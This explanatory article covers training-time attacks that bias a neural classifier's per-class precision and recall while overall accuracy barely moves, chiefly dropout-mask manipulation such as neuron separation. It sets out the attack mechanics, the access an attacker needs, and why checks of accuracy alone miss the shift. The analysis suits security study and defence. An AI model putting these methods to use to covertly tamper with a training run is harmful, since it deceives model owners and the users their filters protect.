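# Training-time attacks that shift a classifier's per-class precision and recall while overall accuracy barely changes

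## Accuracy, precision, recall and control of a training run

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and normal mail. Neural classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples during a training run, and anyone who controls part of that run can influence what they learn. An attacker can use this control to make the classifier predict one class too often or too rarely, while the share of inputs it labels correctly stays close to normal.

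*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an invented case. Ana, a data scientist at a social media company, needs a network that blocks inappropriate images. She outsources the training to cloud machines she does not control. She logs the inputs and outputs of the main operations, confirms that nobody altered the training data, and tests the returned model on new images on her own computer. The results look acceptable, so she deploys the model. The next day, many inappropriate images appear on the site because the model has labelled them "benign".

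One detail of the story is doubtful. Ana checks precision and recall as well as accuracy, and per-class figures should have exposed the change if her test images resembled the ones users upload. Later in the paper, Yuan and colleagues make the narrower claim that such an attack may escape developers who check only overall accuracy. That claim is sound because the three measures count different things.

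### Three measures from one table

Suppose Ana's filter has three classes, "benign", "violent" and "explicit", and she tests it on 200 images whose true classes she knows. A confusion matrix shows the results, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The counts below are made up.

| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted violent | Predicted explicit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
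| Benign | 92 | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Violent | 15 | 42 | 3 | 60 |
| Explicit | 8 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 115 | 50 | 35 | 200 |

**Accuracy** is the share of all test examples that the classifier labels correctly. The correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (92 + 42 + 30) / 200, or 82%.

A class's **precision** is the share of examples predicted to be in the class that really are in it. The model called 115 images benign and was right about 92 of them, so the precision for "benign" is 80%. A class's **recall** is the share of examples really in the class that the model predicted to be in it. The model recognised 92 of the 100 benign images, a recall of 92%. For "violent", the precision is 42 / 50, or 84%, and the recall is 42 / 60, or 70%. Precision is calculated from a column of the table and recall from a row. If a model never predicts a class, the column is empty and the class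 has no precision, so tables of results show "NaN", for "not a number".

Ana's company cares most about the 23 banned images in the "benign" column. Each one lowers the precision of "benign" and the recall of its true class. An attacker who wants more banned images to pass would try to lower the precision of "benign". That would make "benign" the **target class**, the class whose precision or recall the attack is meant to change. The **class share**, the fraction of test examples that belong to a class, is 50% for "benign", 30% for "violent" and 20% for "explicit".

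A fall in precision from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Papers often write the difference in points with a plain percent sign, as Yuan and colleagues do.

### How a neural classifier learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a small transformation such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces one number for each class, called its **logit**, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

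Before training, the weights are random numbers and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes a **batch** of labelled examples, often a hundred or so, and computes their logits. A loss function then measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the labels. The program works backwards through the network to find the **gradient**, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. It moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction and goes on to the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an **epoch**, and a run usually takes several.

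The final weights therefore depend on the training examples, their labels, their order, and whether the program carried out the computation as specified. By design, the program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples before each epoch, so two untampered runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Differences in hardware add a little more variation. This **run-to-run variation** can help hide an attack, since a small loss of accuracy may look like the result of chance.

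### Dropout

Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, adds another random choice. An overfitted network has learned the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. For each example in a batch, the program sets the output of each neuron in a layer to zero with probability *r*, the dropout rate. The default rate in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, is one half. The program multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − *r*) to keep the layer's expected total the same, so at a rate of one half they double. A neuron that is off for an example contributes nothing to the prediction, and that example does not change its weights. Because the set of active neurons keeps changing, neurons cannot adapt too closely to one another.

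The **dropout mask** is a grid of ones and zeros that records which neurons are off for each example in one training step. It has a row for each example and a column for each neuron. Under honest dropout at a rate of one half, every neuron learns from about half of the examples of each class in every epoch. Someone who picks the mask can choose which examples each neuron learns from. The neuron separation attack, the one used in Ana's case, hides almost all training examples from a small group of neurons so that the group comes to favour or disfavour one class.

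After training, the software switches dropout off, so every neuron takes part in every prediction. Neurons that learned from a skewed selection then bias the finished model's logits, even though the code that made the selection no longer runs.

This would not have shown up in Ana's logs. An observer can check that a dropout layer switched off the expected number of neurons and scaled the surviving values correctly, but a hand-picked mask can pass both checks. Yuan and colleagues add that recording every mask takes substantial resources, and that an accused provider could always say the mask came up by chance. The resources needed are a real obstacle, but the appeal to chance is weak if somebody kept the masks, because at a dropout rate of one half the probability that a given neuron is dropped for 100 examples in a row is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

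### Who can touch a training run

Attacks on training are generally called poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, distinguishes between owners who train a model themselves on outside data and owners who give their dataset to a third party and get back a trained model. Both arrangements involve several people besides the owner, and their access differs considerably.

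| Who | Data | Labels | Random choices | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Yes | Only if labels come with the data | No | No |
| Label vendor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Library maintainer, or an intruder in the library | Only what passes through the library's code | Only what passes through the library's code | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insider at the owner's firm or the cloud company | With access to storage | With access to storage | With administrator rights | With administrator rights |

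A data supplier often cannot control the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared database but anti-virus software assigns the labels. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning. A label vendor does control the labels and can use **label flipping**, which means changing the labels of chosen training examples without changing the examples themselves.

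Control over source code is a separate capability in the same taxonomy, and it includes control over the random number generator and third-party libraries. An attacker with this control does not always know the labels. A dropout function normally receives only the previous layer's outputs, so an intruder who has replaced only that function cannot simply look up which rows of the mask belong to violent images, but a cloud operator can. According to Cinà and colleagues, an owner who outsources the whole run never learns which dataset the trainer used, and the owner's remaining safeguard is to test the model on separate data.

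An attacker with that much access could presumably edit the model directly instead of manipulating dropout masks. Yuan and colleagues give three reasons for using the masks. Rogue employees and intruders in a software library are more likely to be discovered if they change the training code openly, a cloud company can blame an odd mask on chance, and some attackers may have access to only one component. The third reason is the most convincing in principle, but their own software supports it least, since they concede that installing their attack takes about as much effort as modifying the whole framework. They suggest that an attack on the random number generator alone might take less effort, but leave this to later research.

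### Per-class attacks and other kinds of poisoning

A **per-class attack** is a training-time attack that changes the precision or recall of a target class on ordinary inputs, without using a trigger. It is easy to confuse with three better-known kinds of poisoning.

Some attackers want to make a model perform badly overall. This can work against an owner who trains on poisoned data from outside, but Cinà and colleagues consider it unworkable when training is outsourced, because a model with poor accuracy would fail the owner's test. A per-class attack avoids this problem, at least when the owner tests only accuracy.

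Other attackers want the model to get a few particular inputs wrong, such as one photograph of one person. They usually need to know those inputs in advance, and the effect is not expected to extend to other members of the same class. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the chosen inputs, so the class's measured precision and recall may not change at all. Subpopulation poisoning, which affects all inputs that share certain features, falls between this and a per-class attack.

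A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker must both interfere with training and be able to alter inputs once the model is in use. A backdoored model can look perfect when tested on clean images. A per-class attack affects ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, but an owner who calculates precision and recall for each class on any representative test set can see the damage.

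Researchers do not agree on names for these attacks, especially on the use of "integrity" and "availability". In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, an availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. An integrity violation forces the system to "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". By these definitions, Ana's filter suffered an integrity violation, because it kept working and its errors served the attacker's objective.

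The taxonomy's finer categories fit per-class attacks less well. It describes availability poisoning as indiscriminate damage to all samples, and targeted and backdoor poisoning as damage to a small set of them, but a per-class attack may affect a class that makes up half of all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify the dropout attack by the attacker's access, placing it under supply-chain model poisoning, which is separate from both integrity and availability. Alina Oprea co-wrote both the taxonomy and the dropout paper, so the attack's inclusion is not independent evidence of its importance.

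*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) reserves "integrity" for attacks on chosen instances and extends "availability" to single classes. One form of its class-oriented poisoning damages a victim class and is meant to spare the others. By the paper's definitions, class-oriented poisoning is therefore an availability attack, although the NIST definitions point to integrity.

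An older scheme, from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), names attacks by the direction of the error. It considers filters with two classes, harmful and benign. Integrity attacks let harmful inputs through, and availability attacks usually block benign ones. Ana's case is again an integrity attack, but if the attacker had used the same method to tilt the filter the other way, it would have been an availability attack. The scheme does not readily cover three or more classes, which the paper leaves to future work.

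Terminology also varies in other ways. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes availability attacks, which usually need to alter all of the training data, from "indiscriminate data poisoning", although both aim to lower overall accuracy. Yuan and colleagues use "targeted attack" both for an attack on a class's precision and for an attack on a few test samples. A new edition of the taxonomy may settle some of this, but the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November 2026 concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as make predictions. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

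### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on per-class attacks comes from arithmetic on the confusion matrix and from experiments in which researchers attack their own models. The arithmetic can establish how far precision and recall may move at a given accuracy for any classifier, but not whether an attacker can cause such a shift. The experiments show that a method works on a particular network and dataset, and how much it lowers accuracy. They provide little evidence about how often anyone tries such attacks outside a laboratory.

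Measurements on a finished model can reveal a shift larger than run-to-run variation would explain, but they aren't enough to establish whether an attack, a software bug or poor training data caused it. Checks on the training run help narrow down the cause because they test whether the trainer did the promised computation, though a check that covers the arithmetic may still miss the random choices. Incident reports and surveys are the only direct evidence about deployed systems, and they cover only what somebody noticed and was willing to disclose.

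## Theory: why accuracy can stay still while precision and recall move

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Every correct prediction belongs to one true class, so accuracy can be built up class by class. A class that makes up 30% of the test set and has a recall of 70% contributes 21 percentage points. Adding up the contributions gives an identity that holds for any classifier:

accuracy = sum over all classes of (class share × recall)

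For Ana's filter, accuracy is 0.50 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.75, or 82%, the figure on the diagonal of the table. The identity follows from the definitions in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024). When all classes are the same size, accuracy is the plain average of the recalls.

Accuracy also equals the sum, over all classes, of each class's precision times its share of the model's predictions. An attack changes these shares along with precision. If a model predicts a class twice as often and its precision for that class halves, the product stays the same. The recall formula is better for working out how an attack affects accuracy, because its weights are the class shares, which depend only on the test set.

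### The cost of destroying a class's recall

If an attack reduces one class's recall to zero and leaves the recall of every other class unchanged, accuracy falls by that class's share of the test examples times its old recall. This is the largest drop in accuracy an attack can cause by changing only that class's recall.

Yuan and colleagues produced almost exactly this situation with their sample dropping attack, which uses the dropout mask to hide the target class's training examples from the network. They targeted the digit zero in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, planes in CIFAR-10, and apples in CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

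| Dataset | Class share | Recall before and after | Predicted accuracy loss (points) | Reported loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 10% | 98.9% to 0.5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 84.5% to 0% | 8.45 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 80.2% to 0% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The CIFAR-10 result matches the prediction to within rounding. Accuracy can also fall by less than predicted, because a model that never predicts "plane" no longer mistakes birds for planes and may label some of those birds correctly.

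The CIFAR-100 loss is larger than predicted, and larger even than the class share, so either the attack also damaged other classes or chance played a part. Chance is a reasonable explanation because the best of the five untampered runs reached 61.9%, one point above their average.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) gives a looser bound, the class share alone. This bound holds only for attacks whose errors fall on the target class's own examples, though Dahme describes it as valid for any attack method.

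### Precision attacks take their errors from other classes

A precision attack adds **false positives**, such as the 23 banned images in Ana's "benign" column. These come from other classes and lower their recall, so the target class's share of the data does not limit the damage to overall accuracy. A model that labels every CIFAR-100 image "apple", for example, has perfect recall for apples but an overall accuracy of 1%.

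The number of false positives follows from the definitions. The target examples that the model recognises make up class share × recall of the test set. Precision is that quantity divided by itself plus the false positives, and rearranging gives:

false positives, as a share of the test set = class share × recall × (1/precision − 1)

In Yuan and colleagues' best-known result, the neuron separation attack on CIFAR-100 lowered precision for apples from 81.7% to 47.1% and raised recall from 80.2% to 98.0%. These percentages can be converted to image counts because the test set has 10,000 images, 100 for each class.

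- Before the attack, false positives were 0.01 × 0.802 × (1/0.817 − 1) of the test set, or about 18 images.
- After it, they were 0.01 × 0.980 × (1/0.471 − 1), or about 110 images.

The attack therefore added about 92 false positives, and the model also recognised about 18 more apples. If the model had previously labelled all 92 images correctly, accuracy would fall by 92 − 18 = 74 images in 10,000, or 0.74 points. The other 99 classes would lose less than one image each on average. Precision can fall by 34.6 points with so few changed predictions because the class has only 100 members.

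The same calculation works for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | False positives before and after | Extra target images recognised | Largest possible accuracy loss (points) | Reported change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21 to 46 | 6 | 0.19 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 to 509 | 105 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 to 110 | 18 | 0.74 | +0.3 |

The actual loss in accuracy is usually below the maximum because the model had already misclassified some of the images that became false positives. If a model used to call a pear a "bottle" and now calls it an "apple", accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 1.5 points implies that about 255 of the 355 new false positives had previously been classified correctly and about 100 had not. On MNIST, the untampered network misclassified only 2.6% of images, so few changes of this kind were possible and the loss is close to the maximum.

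In the CIFAR-100 case, correcting the predictions on all 92 images could have raised accuracy by at most 0.18 points, even if all of them had been misclassified before. The reported rise was 0.3 points, so other predictions must have differed too. The rise is probably due to comparing the attacked run with the smallest accuracy loss to a baseline averaged over five runs. The attacked model is 0.7 points less accurate than the best untampered run.

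### How far the image counts can be trusted

One of the three assumptions behind the counts is that the test classes are equal in size, which is true of the two CIFAR sets and nearly true of MNIST. This matters because precision depends on how common a class is. After the CIFAR-100 attack, the model labeled about 1.1% of non-apple images "apple". If apples made up half of all images and the error rates within each class stayed the same, apple precision would fall only from about 99.8% to 98.9%. An attack on a very common class, such as "benign" on most social media sites, may therefore barely change that class's precision. Checking the recall of the rare banned classes would be a better way to detect such an attack.

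The calculation also treats the baseline figures, which are averages over five runs, as if they came from a single model. A count computed from average precision and recall is not quite the average count, but the error is probably small where the runs had similar results.

The weakest assumption is that the attack changes predictions only by moving them to the target class. Yuan and colleagues also report twelve single CIFAR-10 runs of a variant that works without the true labels, and the precision of the intended class fell in eleven of them. In seven of those eleven, accuracy fell by more than the maximum calculated from the formula, exceeding it by up to 1.5 points. Some of the excess may be run-to-run variation, but the attack may also have harmed the network in ways unrelated to the target class.

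### How much room a given accuracy leaves

More generally, the error rates of two models limit how often they can disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong about any example they disagree on. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses this to prove that if one model has error rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most a fraction 2R + ε of examples.

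They state the result for two classes, but the reasoning holds for any number. An untampered CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 17.2% and a competitor 1.5 points worse could give different answers on up to 35.9% of images. For the MNIST network and a competitor 0.2 points worse, the limit is 5.4%. An attacker could therefore change more predictions in a less accurate model for the same loss of accuracy, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that precision fell most on CIFAR-100 and least on MNIST. They suggest that larger models and more complex datasets offer more "leeway". Their experiments cannot separate that explanation from the simpler one based on error rates, because the network, the dataset and the accuracy all changed together.

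The limit does not guarantee that such a competitor exists, or that an attacker could train it. Marx and colleagues therefore searched for competitors directly, using an optimisation method to find the linear model whose predictions conflict most with the original's. On a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the original but gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of people. An attacker would want the disagreements to favour one class, which is a stricter requirement than disagreement alone.

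### A constant push towards one class

The image counts describe the results of attacks. A simple model of a classifier with two classes, "target" and "other", helps explain why making the classifier slightly more likely to predict one class can reduce accuracy very little.

If the classifier gives an example a probability *p* of being in the target class, the example's **log-odds** are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50%, positive above that and negative below. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, 30% of the examples to which it gives a probability of 30% are in the target class. If the classifier is well calibrated, a threshold at log-odds of zero gives the best accuracy.

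An attacker now adds a constant *b* to the log-odds of every example. With *b* = 1, the model predicts the target class whenever its true probability is above about 27%. The only predictions to change are those for examples whose log-odds were between −*b* and 0. Let *d* be the density of examples at the boundary, that is, the fraction of test examples per unit of log-odds near zero. For a small *b*:

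changed predictions ≈ *d* × *b*

Each change costs little, because the model was nearly undecided about these examples. Switching an example with probability *p* from "other" to "target" lowers the chance of a correct answer from 1 − *p* to *p*, a loss of 1 − 2*p*. At a distance *u* below the boundary, this is about *u*/2. Adding up the losses from *u* = 0 to *u* = *b* gives:

accuracy loss ≈ *d* × *b*²/4

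Halving the push *b* halves the number of changed predictions but divides the accuracy loss by four, because accuracy is at its maximum when *b* is zero and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum. Precision and recall are not at a maximum there, so they change as soon as *b* moves away from zero.

In a hypothetical case, the target class makes up 10% of examples, its precision and recall are both 80%, and *d* is 3% per unit of log-odds. A push of *b* = 1 then changes 3% of predictions and lowers accuracy by 0.75 points, from 96% to 95.25%. Recall rises to about 91% and precision falls to about 70%.

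With more than two classes, changing a prediction can lower accuracy even less. If an example's two most likely classes have probabilities of 32% and 28%, switching the prediction from the first to the second lowers expected accuracy on that example by only 4 percentage points.

Earlier statistical work supports the individual steps. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, express the accuracy lost by departing from the best possible decisions in the same way, as the average of |2*p* − 1| over the examples whose predictions change. They also assume a limit on how many examples lie near the boundary. When the number of examples within a small distance of 50% grows in proportion to that distance, their bound on the loss from these examples grows with the square of the distance, as it does here. If no examples lie near the boundary, a small push changes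 no predictions.

Friedman's *Comment* (2006) gives a related reason why error rates are insensitive. A classifier reaches the minimum error rate if it ranks the right class first, however poor its probabilities are otherwise. Friedman was replying to Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, which describes a "flat maximum effect" in classifiers that add up weighted inputs, where weights quite far from the best ones often perform almost as well. Hand's argument relies on correlations between the inputs, so it parallels the derivation above but does not prove it.

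### Testing the derivation

Neural networks are often badly calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older and three newer image models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier research had mostly found networks to be overconfident, but the newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate, with an average gap of 9.4 points between its confidence and its accuracy. The older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, with an average gap of 3.8 points.

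This kind of miscalibration does not necessarily undermine the derivation. If a model's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, the boundary is still in the right place and a push of *b* has the effect of a push of *b*/2, so the loss in accuracy is still quadratic in *b*. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one suitable number, reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. Much of its miscalibration was therefore of this harmless kind.

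The derivation has a bigger problem when the model already leans towards or against a class. If the untampered model leans towards the target class by an amount *a*, a further push of *b* lowers accuracy by about *d* × (*b*² + 2*ab*)/4. The 2*ab* term is proportional to *b*, so even a small push noticeably lowers accuracy. If the model leans against the target, *a* is negative and a small push raises accuracy.

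*Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a model's "effective prior", the class shares implied by its own predictions, can differ from the class frequencies in its training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) provides a test. It adjusted models trained on uneven data to a test set with equal classes, starting from either the training frequencies or the model's average predictions. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy was 33.0% with the average predictions and 28.0% with the training frequencies. On CIFAR-100, the choice made almost no difference.

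The neuron separation attack also pushes some images more than others, rather than all by a constant amount, because the separated neurons respond differently to different images. Yuan and colleagues still found that precision began to collapse before accuracy as they exposed the separated neurons to more examples, which we would expect from the derivation.

Their twelve single runs give less support to the quadratic formula. In the four runs where the intended class gained fewer than 200 predictions, accuracy still fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points, although the formula implies almost no loss. In the run with the largest shift, the class gained about 1,360 predictions and accuracy fell by 9.4 points. Between these extremes, the loss rises roughly linearly with the number of predictions gained. The approximation doesn't hold for large shifts, and variation between runs may hide the quadratic pattern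 for small ones. The derivation therefore helps explain why shifts with little accuracy loss are possible, but it shouldn't be used to predict how much accuracy a dropout attack will remove.

### The same adjustment in ordinary use

Engineers add constants to logits for legitimate reasons, such as correcting for **prior shift**, a change in class shares between training and use. During an outbreak, for example, a diagnostic model should predict the disease more often even though its symptoms haven't changed. Sipka and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is equivalent to adding a constant to each class's logit. A push of *b* towards the target therefore has the same effect as correcting for an increase in the odds of that class by a factor of *e*<sup>*b*</sup>.

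Using the wrong class shares can greatly reduce accuracy. A network trained on equal classes and tested on a very uneven version of CIFAR-100 scored 63.8% without correction and 69.1% when corrected with the true shares. On Places365, the scores were 58.2% and 88.1%. The shares in these cases were badly wrong for many classes at once, so the results do not contradict the claim that a small push towards one class barely changes overall accuracy, but they show how quickly the loss can grow. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of decision trees, also warns that a model trained with one class over-represented favours that class, and that its overall accuracy "will almost always suffer" without a correction.

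Adding constants to the logits can also help rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract from each logit the logarithm of the class's frequency in training, multiplied by a tunable factor. They tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest, so the constants for those two classes differed by about 4.6. The average of the per-class error rates fell from 27.2% to 22.6%, and to 19.1% with the best factor. The network itself did not change, so the constants alone redistributed recall among its classes.

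An experiment in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) comes closest to the situation an attacker wants. It compared training methods on a version of CIFAR-100 with uneven class sizes. One method showed the network all classes equally often, and another combined this with logit adjustment.

| Classes | Equal sampling | Equal sampling and logit adjustment | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
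| Common | 64.3% | 48.7% | −15.6 |
| Medium | 49.7% | 51.0% | +1.3 |
| Rare | 18.2% | 31.4% | +13.2 |
| All | 45.8% | 45.0% | −0.8 |

The figures for each group are average recalls. Nobody was attacking this network, and the changes are spread over whole groups of classes. The two models still differ by less than one point in overall accuracy.

### Averaged scores can hide the shift too

Many researchers report **macro-averaged F1** because they do not trust accuracy. A class with precision *P* and recall *R* has an F1 score of 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores over all classes. Opitz quotes papers that choose this metric to give all classes equal weight. Equal weight helps little when there are many classes, because each class's score is then only a small part of the mean.

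In the CIFAR-100 case, the score for apples falls from about 0.81 to 0.64, which lowers the average over 100 classes by 0.0017. The images lost by other classes could lower it further, by roughly 0.006 if the model had labelled all 92 correctly before, but the total drop would still be under 0.01. A single class affects the average more when there are only ten. In the CIFAR-10 attack, the score for planes falls from about 0.85 to 0.77, which lowers the average by 0.007 before counting any damage to other classes.

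Opitz points out that some papers use the name "macro F1" for a different formula, which first averages precision and recall over all classes and then combines the two averages. That version is even less sensitive here, because the rise in recall for apples offsets part of the fall in precision. The apple class directly lowers the score by about 0.0008. Macro-averaged recall is useless for detecting this attack, because the target class raises it and, on a test set with equally sized classes, it equals accuracy.

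## Experiments that choose which neurons to drop

Yuan and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) tried to produce the shifts in precision and recall that are arithmetically possible, using an attacker who can only choose which neurons the dropout layer switches off. The attacker cannot directly change the data, labels or weights, and must keep to the stated dropout rate and scale the surviving values as usual. Some versions of the attack require the true labels of the examples in each batch, and others do not.

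A careless choice of neurons does little harm. In a first CIFAR-10 trial, the dropout layer switched off every neuron for the first half of each batch and none for the second half, so the network learned from only half the examples in each step and lost the benefit of dropout. After 12 epochs its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 82.8% for training without the attack. Shuffling probably limited the damage, because an image in the first half of one batch may well land in the second half of a batch in the next epoch. To do lasting damage, the mask has to target something that stays the same from epoch to epoch.

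### Two cruder attacks

In each step, the min activation attack sorts the outputs that enter the dropout layer and switches off the largest half. Yuan and colleagues believe that these strong outputs carry most of the features that distinguish one class from another, so dropping them keeps the network from learning those features. Accuracy fell to 12.1% on MNIST, 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which is about what random guessing would achieve. (The reviewers' summary printed with the paper mistakenly describes the drop to these levels as a reduction "by 10-12%".) Any owner who tests such a model will reject it, so the attack mainly wastes the owner's time and money. It also needs a high dropout rate. The networks recovered at lower rates, although on CIFAR-100 only once the rate was down to 0.1.

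The sample dropping attack switches off every neuron for examples of the target class, then drops neurons at random for the other examples until the batch reaches the required total. In the theory section, this attack reduced the class's recall to almost zero and lowered accuracy by roughly the class's share of the examples. It works only if the dropout rate is higher than the target class's share of the batch, because otherwise the attacker reaches the required total too early.

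The attacker has to hide the class almost completely. Yuan and colleagues also tried switching off 90%, 80% or 70% of the neurons for each target example. On MNIST, recall returned almost to normal even with 90% switched off. The two CIFAR networks recovered more slowly, and their recall was still below normal at 70%. Neither attack produces the model that Ana's case requires, one that still recognises every class but predicts one of them too often.

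### How neuron separation works

In the neuron separation attack, the attacker picks a group of neurons, called the separated neurons, at the start of the run and keeps the same group throughout. For example, the attacker might pick ten of the 100 neurons in a dropout layer just before the output layer, with a dropout rate of one half and "plane" as the target class.

For almost every example, including most planes, the mask switches off all ten neurons. To reach the required 50, it must also switch off about 40 of the other 90, so it drops each of those with a probability of about 44%. Counting the zeros in the mask therefore gives the expected total of about 50.

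Very occasionally, the attacker gives a plane the opposite treatment. The mask switches off the 90 ordinary neurons and a few randomly chosen separated ones, so the prediction depends on the remaining separated neurons. This example has far more than 50 neurons off, but the attack balances the total over the batch of 128 examples.

The separated neurons have had almost no training, so their prediction for the selected plane image is close to a guess and the loss is large. The training step therefore strengthens their connections to the "plane" logit and weakens their connections to the other nine. Without the attack, images of birds and ships that activate the same neurons would soon counteract these changes, but the mask keeps these neurons from training on any birds or ships, so the changes go uncorrected.

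Once training ends, dropout is off and all 100 neurons contribute to every prediction. The separated neurons raise the "plane" logit for any image that activates them, whether or not it shows a plane. The 90 ordinary neurons outweigh them when an image is clear, but some ambiguous images get classified as "plane". The effect resembles the constant push towards one class in the theory section, except that its size varies from image to image.

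The scaling rule also has a small effect. It doubles the surviving values, which is correct if half the neurons survive. Under this attack about 56% of the ordinary neurons survive, so their combined signal is about 11% stronger during training than in the finished model. The ordinary neurons therefore offset the separated neurons slightly less in the finished model than the training figures would suggest.

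### How few examples it takes

By default, Yuan and colleagues separated 10% of the neurons. They selected each target example with a probability of 0.01% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.05% on CIFAR-100. They report that the separated neurons learned from about six examples per run on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 training set, where 4,500 plane images over 12 epochs give an expected 5.4 selections. The same calculation gives 4.5 for CIFAR-100 and only about 2.7 for MNIST, because the MNIST run lasted five epochs.

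The training algorithm may explain why so few examples are enough. All the networks used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If a weight has had almost no gradients, even a small one moves it a long way. With Adam's usual settings and a learning rate of 0.001, the rate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a single gradient can move such a weight by up to about 0.03 in total. This change is small for one weight, but the weights of many separated neurons move in the same direction at once. Under plain gradient descent, the step would be proportional to the gradient, so the attack might need more examples, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

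### Results on three datasets

The three networks were small by current standards. For MNIST, Yuan and colleagues used four fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. For CIFAR-10, they used a short convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. For CIFAR-100, they used a modified VGG-16, a deeper convolutional design from 2014. They trained the networks for 5, 12 and 20 epochs respectively. They attacked only the last dropout layer in each network because the attack works better close to the output. They ran each setting five times. The target classes were again zeros, planes and apples. They say other classes showed similar trends, but give no figures.

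| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision of target class | Recall of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% to 97.2% | 97.9% to 95.6% | 98.9% to 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% to 81.3% | 84.6% to 65.1% | 84.5% to 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% to 61.2% | 81.7% to 47.1% | 80.2% to 98.0% |

On CIFAR-100, more than half of the images that the attacked model classified as apples were something else. On CIFAR-10, precision fell by 19.5 percentage points and accuracy by 1.5. The attack hardly worked on MNIST. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset. They may be right, but the MNIST network also had about half as many selected examples as the CIFAR-10 network, and a fair comparison would hold that number constant.

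### The best of five runs

Each cell of the table compares the average of five runs without the attack to a single attacked run, the one of five that lost the least accuracy. Yuan and colleagues disclose this and argue that a real attacker could also train several models and deliver the best.

A cloud operator could train the model several times and keep the run where the attack worked best, using several times as much computation. An attacker who has compromised a software library could not do this, because the model's owner starts the training and keeps the resulting model. The attack's average result therefore matters more to that attacker than its best result.

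Picking the best of five attacked runs also inflates the reported accuracy. It could hide a real loss of about one point, since the best honest CIFAR-100 run beat the honest average by that much through luck alone. The chosen attacked run scored 0.7 points below the best honest run, which is close to the largest loss that the image counts in the theory section allow. The paper's abstract says that the attack lowers apple precision without "any degradation in model accuracy". Its introduction makes the more defensible claim that accuracy stays within the normal variation of training.

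Averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10, the default setting lowers precision by about 20 points, so the selected run was not an outlier. Yuan and colleagues give no such average for CIFAR-100, so the paper's best-known result rests on a single model.

### Strength against accuracy

An attacker can make the bias stronger by letting the separated neurons learn from more target examples, or by separating more neurons. Yuan and colleagues varied each number separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged five runs at each setting. They lacked the time to do this for CIFAR-100.

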